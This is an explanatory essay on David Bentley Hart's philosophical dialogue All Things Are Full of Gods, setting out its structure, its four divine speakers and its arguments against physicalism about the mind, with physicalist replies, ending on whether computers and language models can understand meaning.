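# David Bentley Hart's All Things Are Full of Gods: structure and argument

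## What is the book, who speaks in it, and where does it stand in Hart's work?

In *All Things Are Full of Gods*, a philosophical dialogue by David Bentley Hart, four Greek gods sit in a garden outside all worlds and argue for six days over whether mind comes from matter or matter from mind. Three of them defend idealism, the view that mind or spirit is more basic than matter, and they identify the most basic mind with God. The fourth defends physicalism, the view that everything real, mind included, is physical or follows wholly from the physical. Hart and his reviewers often call this view "materialism". Yale University Press published the book on 27 August 2024, with the subtitle *The Mysteries of Mind and Life*.

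Hart, born in 1965, is an American philosopher, theologian and essayist who holds a research post at the University of Notre Dame. He comes from an Episcopalian family and converted to Eastern Orthodoxy in his early twenties, though the theologian David Brown (2025), in his *Book review* for the Church Times, thinks he is now too radical for such a narrow label.

The title is a saying that tradition attributes to Thales of Miletus, a Greek philosopher of the sixth century BC. Hart had already defended Thales in a 2016 review for Commonweal, where he complained that the classicist Tim Whitmarsh wrote as if early Greek thinkers and modern materialists meant the same thing by "nature". In the book's introduction, which Nadya Williams quotes in Christianity Today's *David Bentley Hart's Brain-Breaking Argument for the Supremacy of the Mind* (2024), he uses the saying to represent a much broader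 tradition. He writes that most developed philosophies of East and West once took mind or "something mindlike" to be the more original truth of things. These gave way to mechanism, the early modern view that nature consists of purposeless matter moved only by physical forces. Hart treats present-day physicalism as mechanism's descendant and attacks the two together.

Hart began the book as a treatise. According to the Seen & Unseen review *The provocateur philosopher who wants to wean us off the junk food*, he admits that the original was far longer than the 500-odd pages he published, and that he then recast it as a Platonic dialogue. Alec Worrell-Welch writes in *A Philosophy to Generate and Sustain Better Societies* that the book took nearly a decade of work.

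### The plan of the six days

After a short introduction and a note on the characters, only the gods speak. The page numbers below come from the publisher's table of contents, and the descriptions largely follow the outline in Seen & Unseen.

| Part | Title | Pages | Length | Matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day One | Mind, Life, and Pictures of Reality | 15–88 | 74 | The physicalist picture of the world and the older ones |
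| Day Two | Mind and Matter | 89–172 | 84 | The difference in quality between mind and matter |
| Day Three | Brain and Mind | 173–258 | 86 | Theories of how the two relate |
| Day Four | Machine and Soul | 259–320 | 62 | Whether the mind is a computer; whether matter has experience |
| Day Five | Soul and Nature | 321–416 | 96 | Nature as a whole, and the mechanical picture of it |
| Day Six | Nature and Supernature | 417–460 | 44 | Mind as the ground of all reality |
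| Coda | The Age of the Machine | 461–484 | 24 | Modern technology and the problem of evil |

Days One to Four, in which the gods mostly examine physicalist theories of the mind, take up about 306 pages, more than two thirds of the six days. Day Five has 96 pages, and Day Six, where Hart completes the case for God, has 44, or about a tenth of the total. God does come up earlier, and Robert Brennan (2026), in his review *David Bentley Hart*, complains that monotheism simply drops into the conversation on the fifth day. Still, the book's largest claims, about God and the source of all existence, get much less room than the criticism that prepares for them.

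### The rose and the bargain

The opening scene also appeared in the magazine The Lamp as *The Irreducible*. Psyche walks into the garden staring at a red rose in her hand. She tells the others that she did not pick it on impulse. She noticed this blossom among many, wanted it, and hesitated because it looked so well where it grew. She weighed the desire against the reason for leaving it alone, decided, and broke the stem. Then she began to think over what she had done, putting her thoughts into words and logical order. Hephaistos says he has heard better stories from her. Psyche agrees that this one is very ordinary, then draws from it a list of conclusions about the whole of reality.

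Many of her conclusions reject mechanism. She concludes that mental acts do not reduce to material causes, and that consciousness, the unity of the mind, and intentionality (the directedness of thought, will and language towards what they are about) are neither physical phenomena nor products of material forces. She argues that the mechanical view of nature is incoherent and does not fit the evidence. In her view, the brain does not produce the mind, even if the mind works in the world through the brain or as the brain, and no science in its present form will ever give a coherent causal account of how the two relate. She also denies that any machine has ever been conscious or able to think, or ever will be, and that people will be able to download their minds into computers.

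In her positive theses, Psyche goes further and claims that the foundation of reality is spiritual and that the material order, so far as it exists at all, originates there. Every rational act, even recognizing an object, depends on the mind's preoccupation with an infinite horizon of intelligibility, which she calls God. She also gives that name to the infinite act of intelligence through which alone all things exist. She holds that love and reason are inseparable and already present in all organic life, and that life itself is a kind of intelligence that pervades everything.

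Hephaistos finds this "extravagant" on the evidence of one flower. He is right about the evidence so far, and Psyche does not really dispute it. She grants that her conclusions need exposition, and proposes to set out her arguments against physicalism while he objects as he pleases. If she convinces him reasonably well that they hold, he must then let her argue that mind is the ground of reality, and that the infinite mind of God is the source and end of every finite mind. He accepts. The rose gives the speakers an example of mental life that they can return to once the arguments begin.

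Psyche makes a stronger claim in the first half of this bargain than in the second. Against physicalism, she claims that it is logically impossible for purely material causes to produce mental events, whatever neuroscience may discover. But she adds the condition that physical events be "understood mechanistically, at least", which leaves some room for a physicalist whose idea of matter is richer than the mechanical one. For the second half, she promises only to show that her conclusion is reasonable, and more reasonable than any alternative. This is much more modest than her opening list, where she claims that thought and existence are impossible without God. To support the comparison, she still has to show that her conclusion is more reasonable than every rival view, including those that no one in the garden holds.

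### The four speakers and their positions

In *One to Zero*, in The New Atlantis, Charles Carman writes that Psyche, whose name means "soul", presents Hart's position on life and mind. Her husband Eros, the god of love, presents Hart's beliefs about the ultimate ends of desire, and Hermes, the messenger, presents Hart's views on language. Psyche leads, arguing mainly from consciousness, and the other two reach the same conclusions from different starting points. Daniel Walden, in The Bulwark's *God Talk*, observes that Hermes stays in the background until the conversation turns to language, which Hermes regards as the plainest case of intentionality. In Walden's reading, Eros is there to show that a mind reaches out to the world and to other minds, in something like desire, rather than waiting for impressions.

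None of them denies evolution. Hermes says in the opening scene that his own family watched it happen, but he rejects the idea that it was purely mechanical. Hart's idealism doesn't require him to deny that matter exists, either. The reviewer in Seen & Unseen takes him to hold that matter is a manifestation of mind, though Psyche, at the start, reserves judgement on how far the material order exists at all.

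Hephaistos, the lame smith of the gods and maker of ingenious machines, argues the other side alone. He firmly holds that an organism is a machine made of purposeless parts, and that the line between living things and ordinary chemistry is a convention. He extends this view to the gods in the conversation, who he says also arose from the aethers and could in principle dissolve back into them.

He takes several positions on the mind. He first proposes a reduction, which explains a whole entirely by its parts. On this view, mind is the sum of countless tiny processes in the nerves, each of them mindless. He also calls mind an emergent property of the nervous system, meaning a property that the whole has but its parts lack. Then he suggests that mind may simply be identical with the nervous system and its workings. After Psyche presses the difference between inner experience and outward fact,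 he wonders whether unified consciousness could be a trick, put together out of many partial representations. This is illusionism, the view that conscious experience, as we take it to be, is an illusion that the brain produces. Failing that, he says, matter at its most elementary level may have hidden properties that are already in some way subjective. This comes close to panpsychism, the view that the basic constituents of matter have some form of experience.

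These proposals conflict. Illusionists deny the existence of what emergentists try to explain, and panpsychists hold that experience was there from the beginning. By giving the proposals to one character, Hart can cover most physicalist theories and some related ones, but no theory has its own advocate to stay with it and repair it when Psyche finds a fault.

No speaker represents dualism, the familiar view that mind and matter are two different kinds of substance. Worrell-Welch notes its absence, adding that Hart criticises it in detail later on. Hart had already given his reasons for rejecting it in *The Illusionist*, published in The New Atlantis in 2017. In his account, René Descartes, the best-known dualist, accepted that nature is a mindless machine and then tried to fit the mind into it as an exception. Dualism and mechanism thus share one picture of matter, and Hart called both of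 the options it leaves open "equally absurd". But a dualist could agree with most of Psyche's negative theses without moving towards idealism. Since her bargain commits her to beating every alternative, dualism is the absent opponent that matters most for the second half of her bargain.

### Three against one

Several reviewers think the casting tilts the debate. Brown finds the nickname "Phaesty" patronising and notes that Hart even has Hephaistos offer his own lameness as a symbol of the weakness of his case. He adds that the other gods repeatedly dismiss physicalist arguments in unflattering terms, so that readers can reach only one conclusion. Worrell-Welch wishes the gods listened better. He writes that they interrupt and slight one another, and that Hephaistos seldom gets more than passing remarks. The reviewer in Seen & Unseen is milder, but still finds three against one an unfortunate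 weighting and thinks that Hephaistos can look lonely and that his opponents are sometimes a little too pleased with themselves.

Hart seems to have expected this. In a passage that Carman quotes, he says that he sides with the other three speakers, but that "Hephaistos is part of me" and speaks for his own doubts and hesitations. Walden credits him with a Hephaistos who is "reasonable, intelligent, and well read". Ben Dearden, in Wayfare's *The Mysteries of Mind*, thinks that the dialogue form obliged Hart to present materialism in full, where a treatise might have let him use a straw man. Dearden admits that Psyche was always going to win and that Hephaistos sometimes gives in too quickly, to keep the conversation moving, but the victory still feels earned to him.

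The opening scene reflects better on Hart than Worrell-Welch's complaint suggests. Hephaistos speaks at length, and he summarizes Psyche's main objection to physicalism so well that she congratulates him and adopts the summary as her own view. He also does not convert to her position. In the closing lines that Worrell-Welch quotes, he still thinks the two sides may be unable to agree, and they leave the disagreement unresolved and remain friends.

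Hephaistos is a well-drawn opponent, but Hart decides when he runs out of replies. Hart's remark that Hephaistos voices his own doubts shows that Hart took those doubts seriously, but not that a working physicalist would share them. Readers who want to know that must go to the physicalists' own books, and Hart gives them little help in finding the relevant ones. His notes take up about twelve pages and, as Brown points out, he supplies no bibliography. Brennan objects that between pages 241 and 349 Hart takes apart the ideas of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher and the best-known modern illusionist, without making clear which of Dennett's works he has in mind.

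### The book among Hart's works

James Matthew Wilson, in WORLD's *The mysteries of mind*, calls the book an "exasperating, bombastic masterpiece" that completes Hart's long engagement with its subject. Brennan reports that Hart describes it as the book he had always wanted to write. Much of it has precedents in his earlier writing.

In his polemic *Atheist Delusions* (2009), Hart attacked the New Atheists' reasoning and their knowledge of history. Commonweal's *He Who* lists the New Atheists as Richard Dawkins, Christopher Hitchens, Sam Harris and Dennett. Dennett was the only one of the four with a developed theory of the mind, and he became the opponent Hart kept returning to.

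*The Experience of God: Being, Consciousness, Bliss* (2013) is the closest of Hart's other books to *All Things Are Full of Gods*, which he calls its natural successor. There he defended the idea, which he finds in several of the great religions, that God is the fullness of being on which everything else depends, rather than one very powerful being among others. In the part on consciousness, he argued that physical explanation cannot account for experience and that reason depends on absolute values found nowhere in the physical order. The dialogue develops this middle part of the earlier book, together with the topics of life and language, over more than 400 pages.

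Hart's 2017 New Atlantis essay, a review of Dennett's *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, reads in places like a sketch for the negative half of Psyche's case. Hart lists the problems he thinks physicalism cannot solve: consciousness, the unity of perception, intentionality, the logical order of thought, abstract concepts, and the mind's orientation towards truth, goodness and beauty. He introduces the "pleonastic fallacy", his name for the mistake of thinking that many small differences of quantity can add up to an absolute difference of kind. He compares the computer to an abacus, as he does again in the dialogue. He answers illusionism by saying that only a conscious mind can have an illusion, which is the answer Psyche gives Hephaistos on the first morning. The positive half of the case is more tentative in the essay than in the dialogue. Hart ends the essay by suggesting that perhaps the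 mind inhabits a real Platonic order and the mechanical picture is the fantasy, while Psyche asserts this outright and sets out to argue for it.

Hart had already used dialogue in *Roland in Moonlight* (2021), a book of conversations between himself and his dog, often about consciousness. Walden prefers the earlier book, finding that Roland has more humour and personality than any of the gods, and that the gods' voices are hard to tell from one another or from Hart's own.

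The theology at the end of the dialogue belongs to another line of his books. Brown describes Hart as a monist, someone who holds that reality is ultimately one thing or of one kind, and traces this position through *The Experience of God* and *You Are Gods* (2022). Hart reused the subtitle of the second book, *On Nature and Supernature*, as the title of Day Six. The dialogue contains little that is explicitly Christian, and Williams, in Christianity Today, asked where Jesus was in all this. In his next book on the subject, *The Light of Tabor: Toward a Monistic Christology* (2025), Hart applies the monism to the doctrine of who Christ is.

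## Why does the book deny that matter can produce mind?

According to Brennan, Hart proposes in his introduction to show that reducing mind to matter is the most implausible position available, though he grants that many philosophers and scientists hold it. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 52% of respondents accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind. About 32% accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism, which includes dualism, panpsychism and idealism. So Hart is arguing against a majority view, and most of those who hold it already know the standard objections. Psyche and her allies make four main arguments against physicalism, then try to rule out two ways of avoiding them.

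### The first person and the third

Psyche starts from scientific method. In the scene in The Lamp, she reasons roughly as follows:

1. A scientific description is a third-person description. It covers objects, structures and causes that any observer can check, and it leaves out what things are like for the observer.
2. Consciousness exists only in the first person. It is someone's own point of view, and nobody else can inspect it from outside.
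3. So no scientific description, however complete, will explain consciousness.

Psyche's objection would also apply to a more advanced neuroscience. Better equipment would give researchers more correlations between brain events and experiences, but she wants an explanation of the correlations themselves. They also don't establish whether the mind depends on the brain or the reverse. Psyche thinks they fit the idea that the mind uses the brain as an instrument just as well as the idea that the brain produces the mind.

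Hart supports the first premise with history. In passages that Worrell-Welch quotes, he writes that modern science began as a "narrowing of investigative focus" and that people later mistook its restricted view for "the very shape of reality itself". The founders of mechanism deliberately left the mind out of their picture of nature, so Psyche doubts that their successors can recover the mind from what remained. Walden's review in The Bulwark reports a further argument that the first-person view comes first, because a third-person description is an abstraction that some conscious person has to make. This step is weaker than the rest, because a thing can exist without anyone to describe it.

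So far Psyche has argued that science cannot explain how brain events give rise to experience. But the claim in her bargain with Hephaistos was that physical events, understood mechanistically, cannot produce mental events at all. A person could accept the first claim and reject the second by holding that the brain produces the mind in some way that humans will never understand. Philosophers call this view mysterianism, and Hart dismissed it in The New Atlantis as an evasion. Psyche's first argument does not refute it. She admits in the opening scene that the difference between objective and subjective does not by itself rule out hidden propensities in matter that might account for the mind, but she says she has other reasons for the stronger claim.

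The best physicalist reply to the first argument is the "phenomenal concepts" strategy, which the philosopher Brian Loar developed in the 1990s. Loar argued that a gap between two ways of thinking need not be a gap between two things. Suppose someone who has lost track of the date reads a full history of 4 July. She can't learn from it that today is 4 July, because using the concept "today" depends on when she is thinking, but both terms refer to the same day. On Loar's view, we also think about pain in two ways, through a scientific concept of a certain brain state and through a concept we get by feeling pain and recognizing it when it returns. We can't reason from one to the other, even if both refer to the same state. We should therefore expect the gap Psyche describes even if physicalism is true.

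The reply also changes what needs explaining. Psyche asks how the brain causes the mind, but if a pain is a brain state, the brain state doesn't cause the pain. She comes close to allowing for this when she says that an electrical pulse is not a thought, or that if it is, we have "no conceptual grammar for understanding" the identity, and Loar could have agreed with the second of these claims.

Chalmers, who rejects physicalism, answers Loar with the example of a zombie, a creature physically identical to a human being but with no experience. If physics fully explains our special concepts of experience, the zombie has them too, and they can't account for the direct knowledge of pain that we have and it lacks. If physics doesn't explain them, there is still an explanatory gap, now between physics and those concepts. Physicalists reply that the example begs the question, since on their view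 a physical duplicate of a conscious person would be conscious. Psyche's first argument therefore makes a good case that science in its present form cannot derive experience from physics, but it does not show that matter cannot produce or be the mind. She needs the other arguments for that.

### The pleonastic fallacy

The second argument targets gradualism, the view that mind arose through a very long series of small steps. Hart thinks gradualists commit the pleonastic fallacy. In The New Atlantis he accused Dennett of using two kinds of small steps to explain away "an absolute qualitative difference". In evolution, organisms add one small ability after another over millions of years. In a living brain, many mindless processes run at the same moment. Hart argues that in both cases the physicalist adds more of the same and at some point announces that something of a different kind has appeared.

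Psyche repeats the argument in the book, saying that none of the steps seems able to make the "sudden qualitative transition from pure exteriority into an unprecedented inwardness" (quoted in the Seen & Unseen review). Her argument assumes that physical steps only rearrange or add to outward, objective facts. It also assumes that having an inner life is all or nothing, since even the faintest experience is an experience. If both assumptions are true, no number of physical steps will produce an inner life.

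Psyche rejects the usual answer, which is that mind emerges from matter. Hart's example of emergence is water, which puts out fire although hydrogen burns and oxygen feeds a flame. A physicalist may say that the mind emerges from the brain in the same way, as a power of the whole that its parts lack. Psyche replies that water is a case of physical properties arising from other physical properties, which nobody finds puzzling, and that vague talk of emergence beyond such cases is another name for magic. Zachary Gubler explains in a second review for Wayfare that we can see from the character of hydrogen and oxygen how they combine to make water. Inner experience would be a new kind of property, which we could not predict from the character of neurons.

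Brennan calls the pleonastic fallacy the worst of the obscure fallacies in the book. He cites pages 41, 97 and 308 and complains that Hart's definition is not standard and his meaning stays unclear. But Hart coined the term, so there is no standard definition, and his 2017 wording is clear enough. The main problem is that what he defines may not be a fallacy. Affirming the consequent is bad reasoning whatever the subject, but someone who says that a difference in kind grew out of many differences in degree may well be right. For example, there was a time before cats, even though no first cat was born to parents who were not cats.

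*Fallacies* (2017), a short reply to Hart's essay, objects that we nearly always find odd intermediate cases between things that look utterly distinct, and that only the details can show whether a given difference is really a continuum. To call the attempt to bridge such a difference a fallacy "adopts the pretense that we know how those details will work out". In other words, Hart's definition assumes his conclusion by calling the difference *absolute*, which is what he and the physicalist disagree about.

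Hart can drop the name and keep the argument, but then he has to defend the premise that an inner life is all or nothing. The premise is plausible, because it is hard to imagine a creature that neither has an inner life nor lacks one. Physicalists point to people waking from anaesthesia, newborn babies and insects, and suggest that the sharp line we draw may reflect a crude concept. Hart also complains, fairly, that gradualists have explained little so far. Thomas Nagel, reviewing the same Dennett book in The New York Review of Books, notes that Dennett acknowledges that much of it is conjecture. But the lack of a finished explanation does not show that one is impossible, and the water example shows only that chemists have finished their explanation.

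### Why every thought has a purpose

The argument from intentionality concerns the fact that thoughts are about things, and does not depend on what experience feels like. Gubler imagines someone tying a pen to a branch and the wind happening to make it write out the first line of Wordsworth's "Tintern Abbey". Those marks are not about anything, whereas the line Wordsworth wrote is about an abbey. If matter consists only of things like branches and wind, it is hard to see where the aboutness of his thought came from.

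Psyche also finds purpose in every act of knowing. In a speech that Walden quotes, she says that to know anything, the mind must already will to know it, since we do not just receive the world but search for it. But to will something, the mind must already know, at least roughly, what it is looking for. She calls this "mysterious inseparability of knowing and willing" intentionality, and notes that the Latin *intentio* means a reaching out towards an end. Aristotle called such an end a final cause, and the early mechanists removed final causes from nature. So if even simple recognition involves reaching towards an end, every mental act contains something that the mechanical picture excludes.

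Brown also reports Hart's point that no one can establish the material conditions for one definite thought. Two people can think about the same rose with different brain activity, and one person can think of a rose as a flower, a gift or a temptation.

Many physicalists now agree that nature contains modest purposes. Ruth Millikan and other philosophers explain them through natural selection. A heart has the job of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, and nobody had to intend this. Similarly, a state of a frog's brain may be about flies because earlier frogs with that state caught flies and lived to breed. On this account, basic particles have no purposes, but organisms built from them do. Millikan's account also suggests a way out of Psyche's circle. A newborn turns towards faces before it knows anything about them, because this tendency evolved. Turning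 towards a face brings a little knowledge, which guides the next act of attention, and so on. Knowing and willing can then develop together, with neither having to be complete before the other begins.

Hart anticipated part of this. In 2017 he granted that natural selection might preserve useful associations between an animal's behaviour and its surroundings, but he insisted that "there is no such thing as mindless semantics". He thinks a useful association is not yet a meaning. This objection identifies a real weakness in physicalist theories. Frogs snap at any small dark moving thing, and an ancestor's success in feeding this way does not settle whether its brain state meant "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", because in its pond the same objects fit all three descriptions. Human thought does distinguish them. Millikan and others have proposed ways to narrow the meaning down, but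 physicalists do not agree on one. The argument from intentionality is stronger than the pleonastic argument because Hart can name something specific that existing physicalist theories struggle to explain.

A few physicalists go further and deny that we really intend anything. They hold that the brain reacts to its input and we credit ourselves with an intention afterwards. According to Sam Buntz in RealClearBooks' *Escaping the Mind Machine*, Hart replies that they cannot state their theory without using the language of intention that they want to abolish.

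### The unity of experience and Leibniz's mill

Gubler describes someone drinking orange juice outside a café who hears a distant train whistle and smells wisteria. The taste, sound and smell are part of one experience rather than three separate ones. Hart, drawing on Immanuel Kant, argued in The New Atlantis that nobody could perceive anything coherent without this unity. A person needs both the whistle and the scent within a single awareness even to notice that they differ.

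But a brain has billions of parts. Suppose one region unifies the whistle and the scent. That region has parts too, so something else would have to unify those parts, and so on without end. Hart adds that if the series did end, whatever ended it would need to understand the variety of experience before organizing it. He concludes that the mind's unity cannot come from a material thing made of parts.

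Buntz introduces Hart's book with a much older version of the problem. In the *Monadology* (1714), Leibniz asked readers to imagine a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged until a person could walk into it like a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another and nothing that explains a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to simple substances, which have no parts, rather than to machines. His thought experiment combines two of Psyche's arguments, that experience cannot be seen from outside and that a mind is one thing and not a collection of parts.

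Physicalists can answer both halves of the argument. People often miss what a system does when they look at its parts one at a time. A person walking among enlarged water molecules would not see anything wet, and a visitor to a real mill who looked only at single cogs would not see flour being ground. The regress starts only if some *part* of the brain has to do the unifying, and Dennett rejected that assumption for decades. He held that the brain has no inner theatre where everything comes together. In his view, many processes work on the whistle and the scent at once, and they achieve unity together by exchanging results and jointly controlling what the person says and does.

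Some medical evidence favours him. After surgeons cut the main bundle of nerves between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy, some patients in laboratory tests could pick out an object with the left hand while saying they had seen nothing. At least part of their mental unity seems to depend on a physical connection. Psyche could accept this, since she grants that minds and brains normally go together, but she would distinguish coordinated behaviour from a single point of view. Dennett's account explains the behaviour much better than the point of view, and a physicalist who thinks only the behaviour needs explaining is already close to illusionism.

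Hart also tries to separate awareness from its contents. He borrows an exercise, which Buntz quotes, from Kashmiri Shaivism, a school of Hindu thought about a thousand years old. The exercise is to stop thinking for a moment, let thoughts start again, and ask who noticed the pause. Hart's answer is a silent witness behind all particular thoughts. A physicalist will say that noticing the pause was one more mental event, perhaps a memory formed a moment later. The exercise makes vivid the difference between being aware and having particular thoughts, but we can't learn from introspection alone what does the noticing.

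### Could consciousness be an illusion?

Psyche tells Hephaistos on the first morning that an illusion needs a conscious mind to have it. Spencer Klavan (2025), in *The Mind in a Mustard Seed*, makes the same point against Dennett by asking who is being deluded. Hart had argued in 2017 that Dennett confused the question of whether our perceptions are accurate with the question of whether we have any. A person who sees a pink elephant is wrong about the elephant but still has an experience, and Hart thinks this is enough to show that consciousness is not an illusion.

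Keith Frankish, now the main defender of illusionism (interviewed in Maden 2021, *Mind Chat's Philip Goff and Keith Frankish On Why We Are Conscious*), answers that the illusion is a false judgement, not an experience. The brain tracks its own states in a simplified way, which leads us to judge wrongly that they have private, indescribable qualities. To "seem" conscious in this sense, a system only has to represent itself as conscious and act accordingly. If so, the illusion involves no inner experience, and Psyche's reply does not refute illusionism.

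Frankish's answer defeats the quick version of Hart's objection. But a judgement is about something and can be true or false, so Frankish needs a physical account of intentionality. Hart raised this problem in his essay, where he wrote that merely having convictions reveals a person's intentionality. The dispute then returns to Millikan's frogs. Frankish also has to explain why nearly everyone makes the same false judgement and cannot give it up, which he treats as the main task for illusionists.

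Hart's main target is still Dennett, who died a few months before the book appeared, and reviewers disagree about how fairly the book treats him. Brennan says the pages where he wants references are in Days Three and Four, but by Hart's table of contents they run 29 pages into Day Five. Klavan, who also mentions long stretches on Dennett, thinks the gods present physicalist arguments in terms that the physicalists who made them could probably accept.

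References matter here because Dennett's position is easy to caricature. Buntz sums it up as the view that you are not really conscious but only think you are, whereas Dennett usually said that consciousness is real but is not what we take it to be. John Holbo (2017), in *The Fallacy of Unnatural Deceleration?*, raised a similar worry about Hart's earlier essay, which he rather enjoyed although his own views are much closer to Dennett's. He allowed that Dennett oversimplifies in his popular books. But in the discussion below his post, he wrote that anyone who wants to know whether the views are serious has to engage with Dennett's serious work, and he suggested the paper "Real Patterns". Readers of the dialogue cannot easily tell whether its account of Dennett is based on that work or on the popular books.

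### Could matter have had experience all along?

Dearden, Wayfare's first reviewer, quotes Psyche moving from criticism to idealism with the argument that if the physical order can't be the ground of mind, then mind must be the ground of the physical order. Brennan reports a related argument from page 46, that mind and body interact, so they must have some common ground, and Hephaistos is therefore wrong. Neither conclusion follows without further argument. A physicalist can accept a common ground and say it is physical, and a panpsychist can say that mind and matter exist together at every level, with neither producing the other.

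Philip Goff, a philosopher at Durham University, defends panpsychism in *Galileo's Error* (2019). He and Hart largely agree that Galileo and his successors removed the qualities of experience from the scientific picture of nature in the seventeenth century. Goff also accepts that experience could not have arisen from wholly unconscious matter, but he concludes that matter has had it from the start, so evolution never required the step that Psyche calls impossible. The title of Hart's book, a saying attributed to Thales, might also seem to support Goff's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument of Thales that tends towards panpsychism: things with minds move themselves, magnets move themselves, and so magnets have minds.

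*All Things Are Full Of Gods by David Bentley Hart*, a summary of the book, names Goff among the thinkers Hart examines. Hart discusses panpsychism in Day Four. In 2017 he objected that materialist panpsychists only push the question down to the level of atoms, where it is just as mysterious, since an electron with an inner life needs explaining as much as a person with one. Gubler explains that Hart instead thinks of mind as something that pervades living things from the start and gives them their form, not as a property of particles, like mass, that adds up to a human mind when enough of them come together.

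Goff can answer the 2017 objection by pointing out that every theory has to take something as basic, and that Hart takes mind as basic too. Panpsychists have more trouble with the combination problem. Philosophy Now's *Galileo's Error by Philip Goff* describes this as the question of how we get from little conscious things to big ones like human brains, and judges that it leaves a gap at least as wide as the old one. The problem is the argument from unity applied to trillions of tiny experiences instead of trillions of unconscious parts. Goff hopes that a new science of consciousness will solve it.

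Idealists who start from many small minds still face the problem, because those minds are as hard to combine as many small bodies with minds. Some philosophers disagree. The review of *The Mental as Fundamental*, a collection of essays on panpsychism, discusses Michael Blamauer's claim that the problem disappears once we stop giving the smallest things a physical side as well as a mental one, but the reviewer is not persuaded. Hart avoids the problem by starting from a single infinite mind, though he then has to explain how that mind becomes many separate ones.

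## How does the book separate living and speaking beings from machines?

On Day Four the gods discuss functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role in linking what a creature senses to its other mental states and its behaviour. On this view, pain is the state that follows injury and makes a creature wince and protect the injured part. Neurons play this role in humans, but functionalists see no reason why silicon couldn't. Psyche has argued for three days that matter cannot produce a mind, and a thinking computer would be the clearest counterexample.

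### The abacus and the Chinese Room

Hart thinks that a computer's states, like the beads of an abacus, stand for something only because people take them that way. In Dearden's review in Wayfare, Psyche grants that we talk of computers remembering and knowing things, but says that a computer only lights up squiggles on a screen, which a conscious viewer turns into words. In *Materialism and the problem of mind*, an extract from his earlier book *The Experience of God*, Hart similarly observes that a camera does not look at pictures and a television does not watch itself.

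The book also discusses the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagines himself alone in a room while people outside pass him questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He looks up the shapes in an English rule book and passes back the shapes it prescribes as a reply. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker. Searle still understands no Chinese, and he argues that a computer following the same rules would understand none either. Hart agrees, and in a passage that Dearden quotes, he says that such a translation gives no evidence of "any semantic knowledge involved at any point in the process".

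Functionalists usually reply that Searle is only one part of the system, like a region of a brain, and that the understanding may belong to the man, the rule book and the notes together. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules and do the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But a functionalist can say that the memorized program would amount to a second mind sharing his brain, which could understand Chinese even if Searle didn't. This sounds bizarre, but so is the example, since one reply might take him many lifetimes. The Chinese Room shows that correct answers don't prove understanding, but not that a system can never understand if its parts don't. For that, Hart has to rely on his earlier arguments against physicalism.

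Hart also goes further than Searle, who allowed in 1980 that a computer follows rules for handling symbols. In *The Pool of Narcissus*, his essay on chatbots in Das Goetheanum, Hart says that even a program's syntax does not exist inside the machine, and that its operations "are not even computations" except to the person who reads the results. He compares thinking otherwise to confusing a book's ink, paper and glue with its contents.

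This is too strong, because the structure of a program does exist in the machine as a pattern of causes and effects. Someone has to move each bead of an abacus, but a computer's states bring about its next states in an orderly way, and different input would have led to different states, whether or not anyone was watching. An automatic pilot, for example, keeps a plane level while the crew attend to other things. Hart can still say that the pattern is not *about* anything until a mind interprets it, which is again the dispute over intentionality.

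### Language as a cause "from above"

Hermes thinks intentionality is easiest to see in language. In the speech Walden quotes in The Bulwark, Hermes admits that we might seem to be merely responding to a stimulus when we take smoke as a sign of fire, or a friend's expression as a sign of displeasure. He thinks nobody can say this of language, where meaning is "generated and shared entirely by meaning".

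Hart concludes that language shapes matter from above. He calls it "a kind of formal causality" on page 264, which Gubler quotes in his review for Wayfare. The Society of Catholic Scientists explains a formal cause, a term from Aristotle, as the organizing principle that makes a thing what it is, which is more than its outward shape. For example, when someone writes "The train is late", the chemistry of ink would allow those letters in any order, but they stand in this order because of what the writer means.

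A physicalist can accept this explanation and add that meaning something is a brain state, and that this state moves the writer's hand. The two explanations can both be true, just as we can correctly explain a traffic jam by a closed lane or by each driver braking.

Hart argues that physicalists cannot explain meaning from the bottom up. In Das Goetheanum he discusses Merge, which the linguists Noam Chomsky and Robert Berwick consider the most basic operation in language. Merge joins two items into a unit, such as "read books", which can then be joined to another item, as in "will read books". Hart objects that Merge is simple only within a language that already has nouns, verbs and the rest of its structure. He adds that no one has ever found a human culture with a primitive language.

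The lack of primitive languages today is weak evidence, because everyone alive descends from people who already spoke. A language that began recently is a better test. In the late 1970s, deaf children in Nicaragua who had used only improvised gestures at home met in new schools and created a sign language. Ann Senghas and colleagues reported in 2004 that the first pupils often showed rolling and descending in a single movement, while later pupils tended to use separate signs in sequence. So at least some grammar can develop in stages. Hart could reply that the children had minds and meant things from the beginning. That point supports his view that syntax does not come before meaning, but not his picture of language as a system that works only when complete.

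### Is *Anna Karenina* random?

Hermes also makes a mathematical argument, which Carman quotes at length in The New Atlantis. If a sequence of twenty numbers repeats a thousand times, we can shorten it to the twenty numbers and an instruction to repeat them, but a random string of twenty thousand numbers cannot be shortened this way. Hermes says that the text of *Anna Karenina*, considered only as a sequence of letters, is "utterly random", and that no conceivable algorithm could reproduce it. Yet its meaning becomes richer and more exact as the novel goes on. He concludes that meaning increases as pattern decreases. Carman turns this into a formula, in which a text's meaning rises towards 1 while the predictability of its letters falls towards 0. If that is right, a text's meaning does not lie in the statistical patterns that language models learn.

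We can test this claim with information theory, which measures randomness in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. With 26 letters and a space, random text carries log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits per character. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the bits per character in English by having people guess a text letter by letter and counting their guesses. When they knew the previous hundred letters, his estimate was between 0.6 and 1.3, or near one. An English translation of *Anna Karenina* has roughly two million characters, so it would take about 9.5 million bits to store if it were random, but only about two million at one bit per character.

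Computers get similar results. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used a language model called Chinchilla to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 8.3% of their original size, or about 0.66 bits per byte. That figure excludes the model, which is much larger than the text. The Hutter Prize, a contest to compress the same billion bytes, does count the decompression program. By 2024 the winners could reproduce the text exactly from a program and data totaling about 111 million bytes, about a ninth of the text's length. Mathematicians call a string random if no program much shorter than the string can produce it, so by that definition the text is not random.

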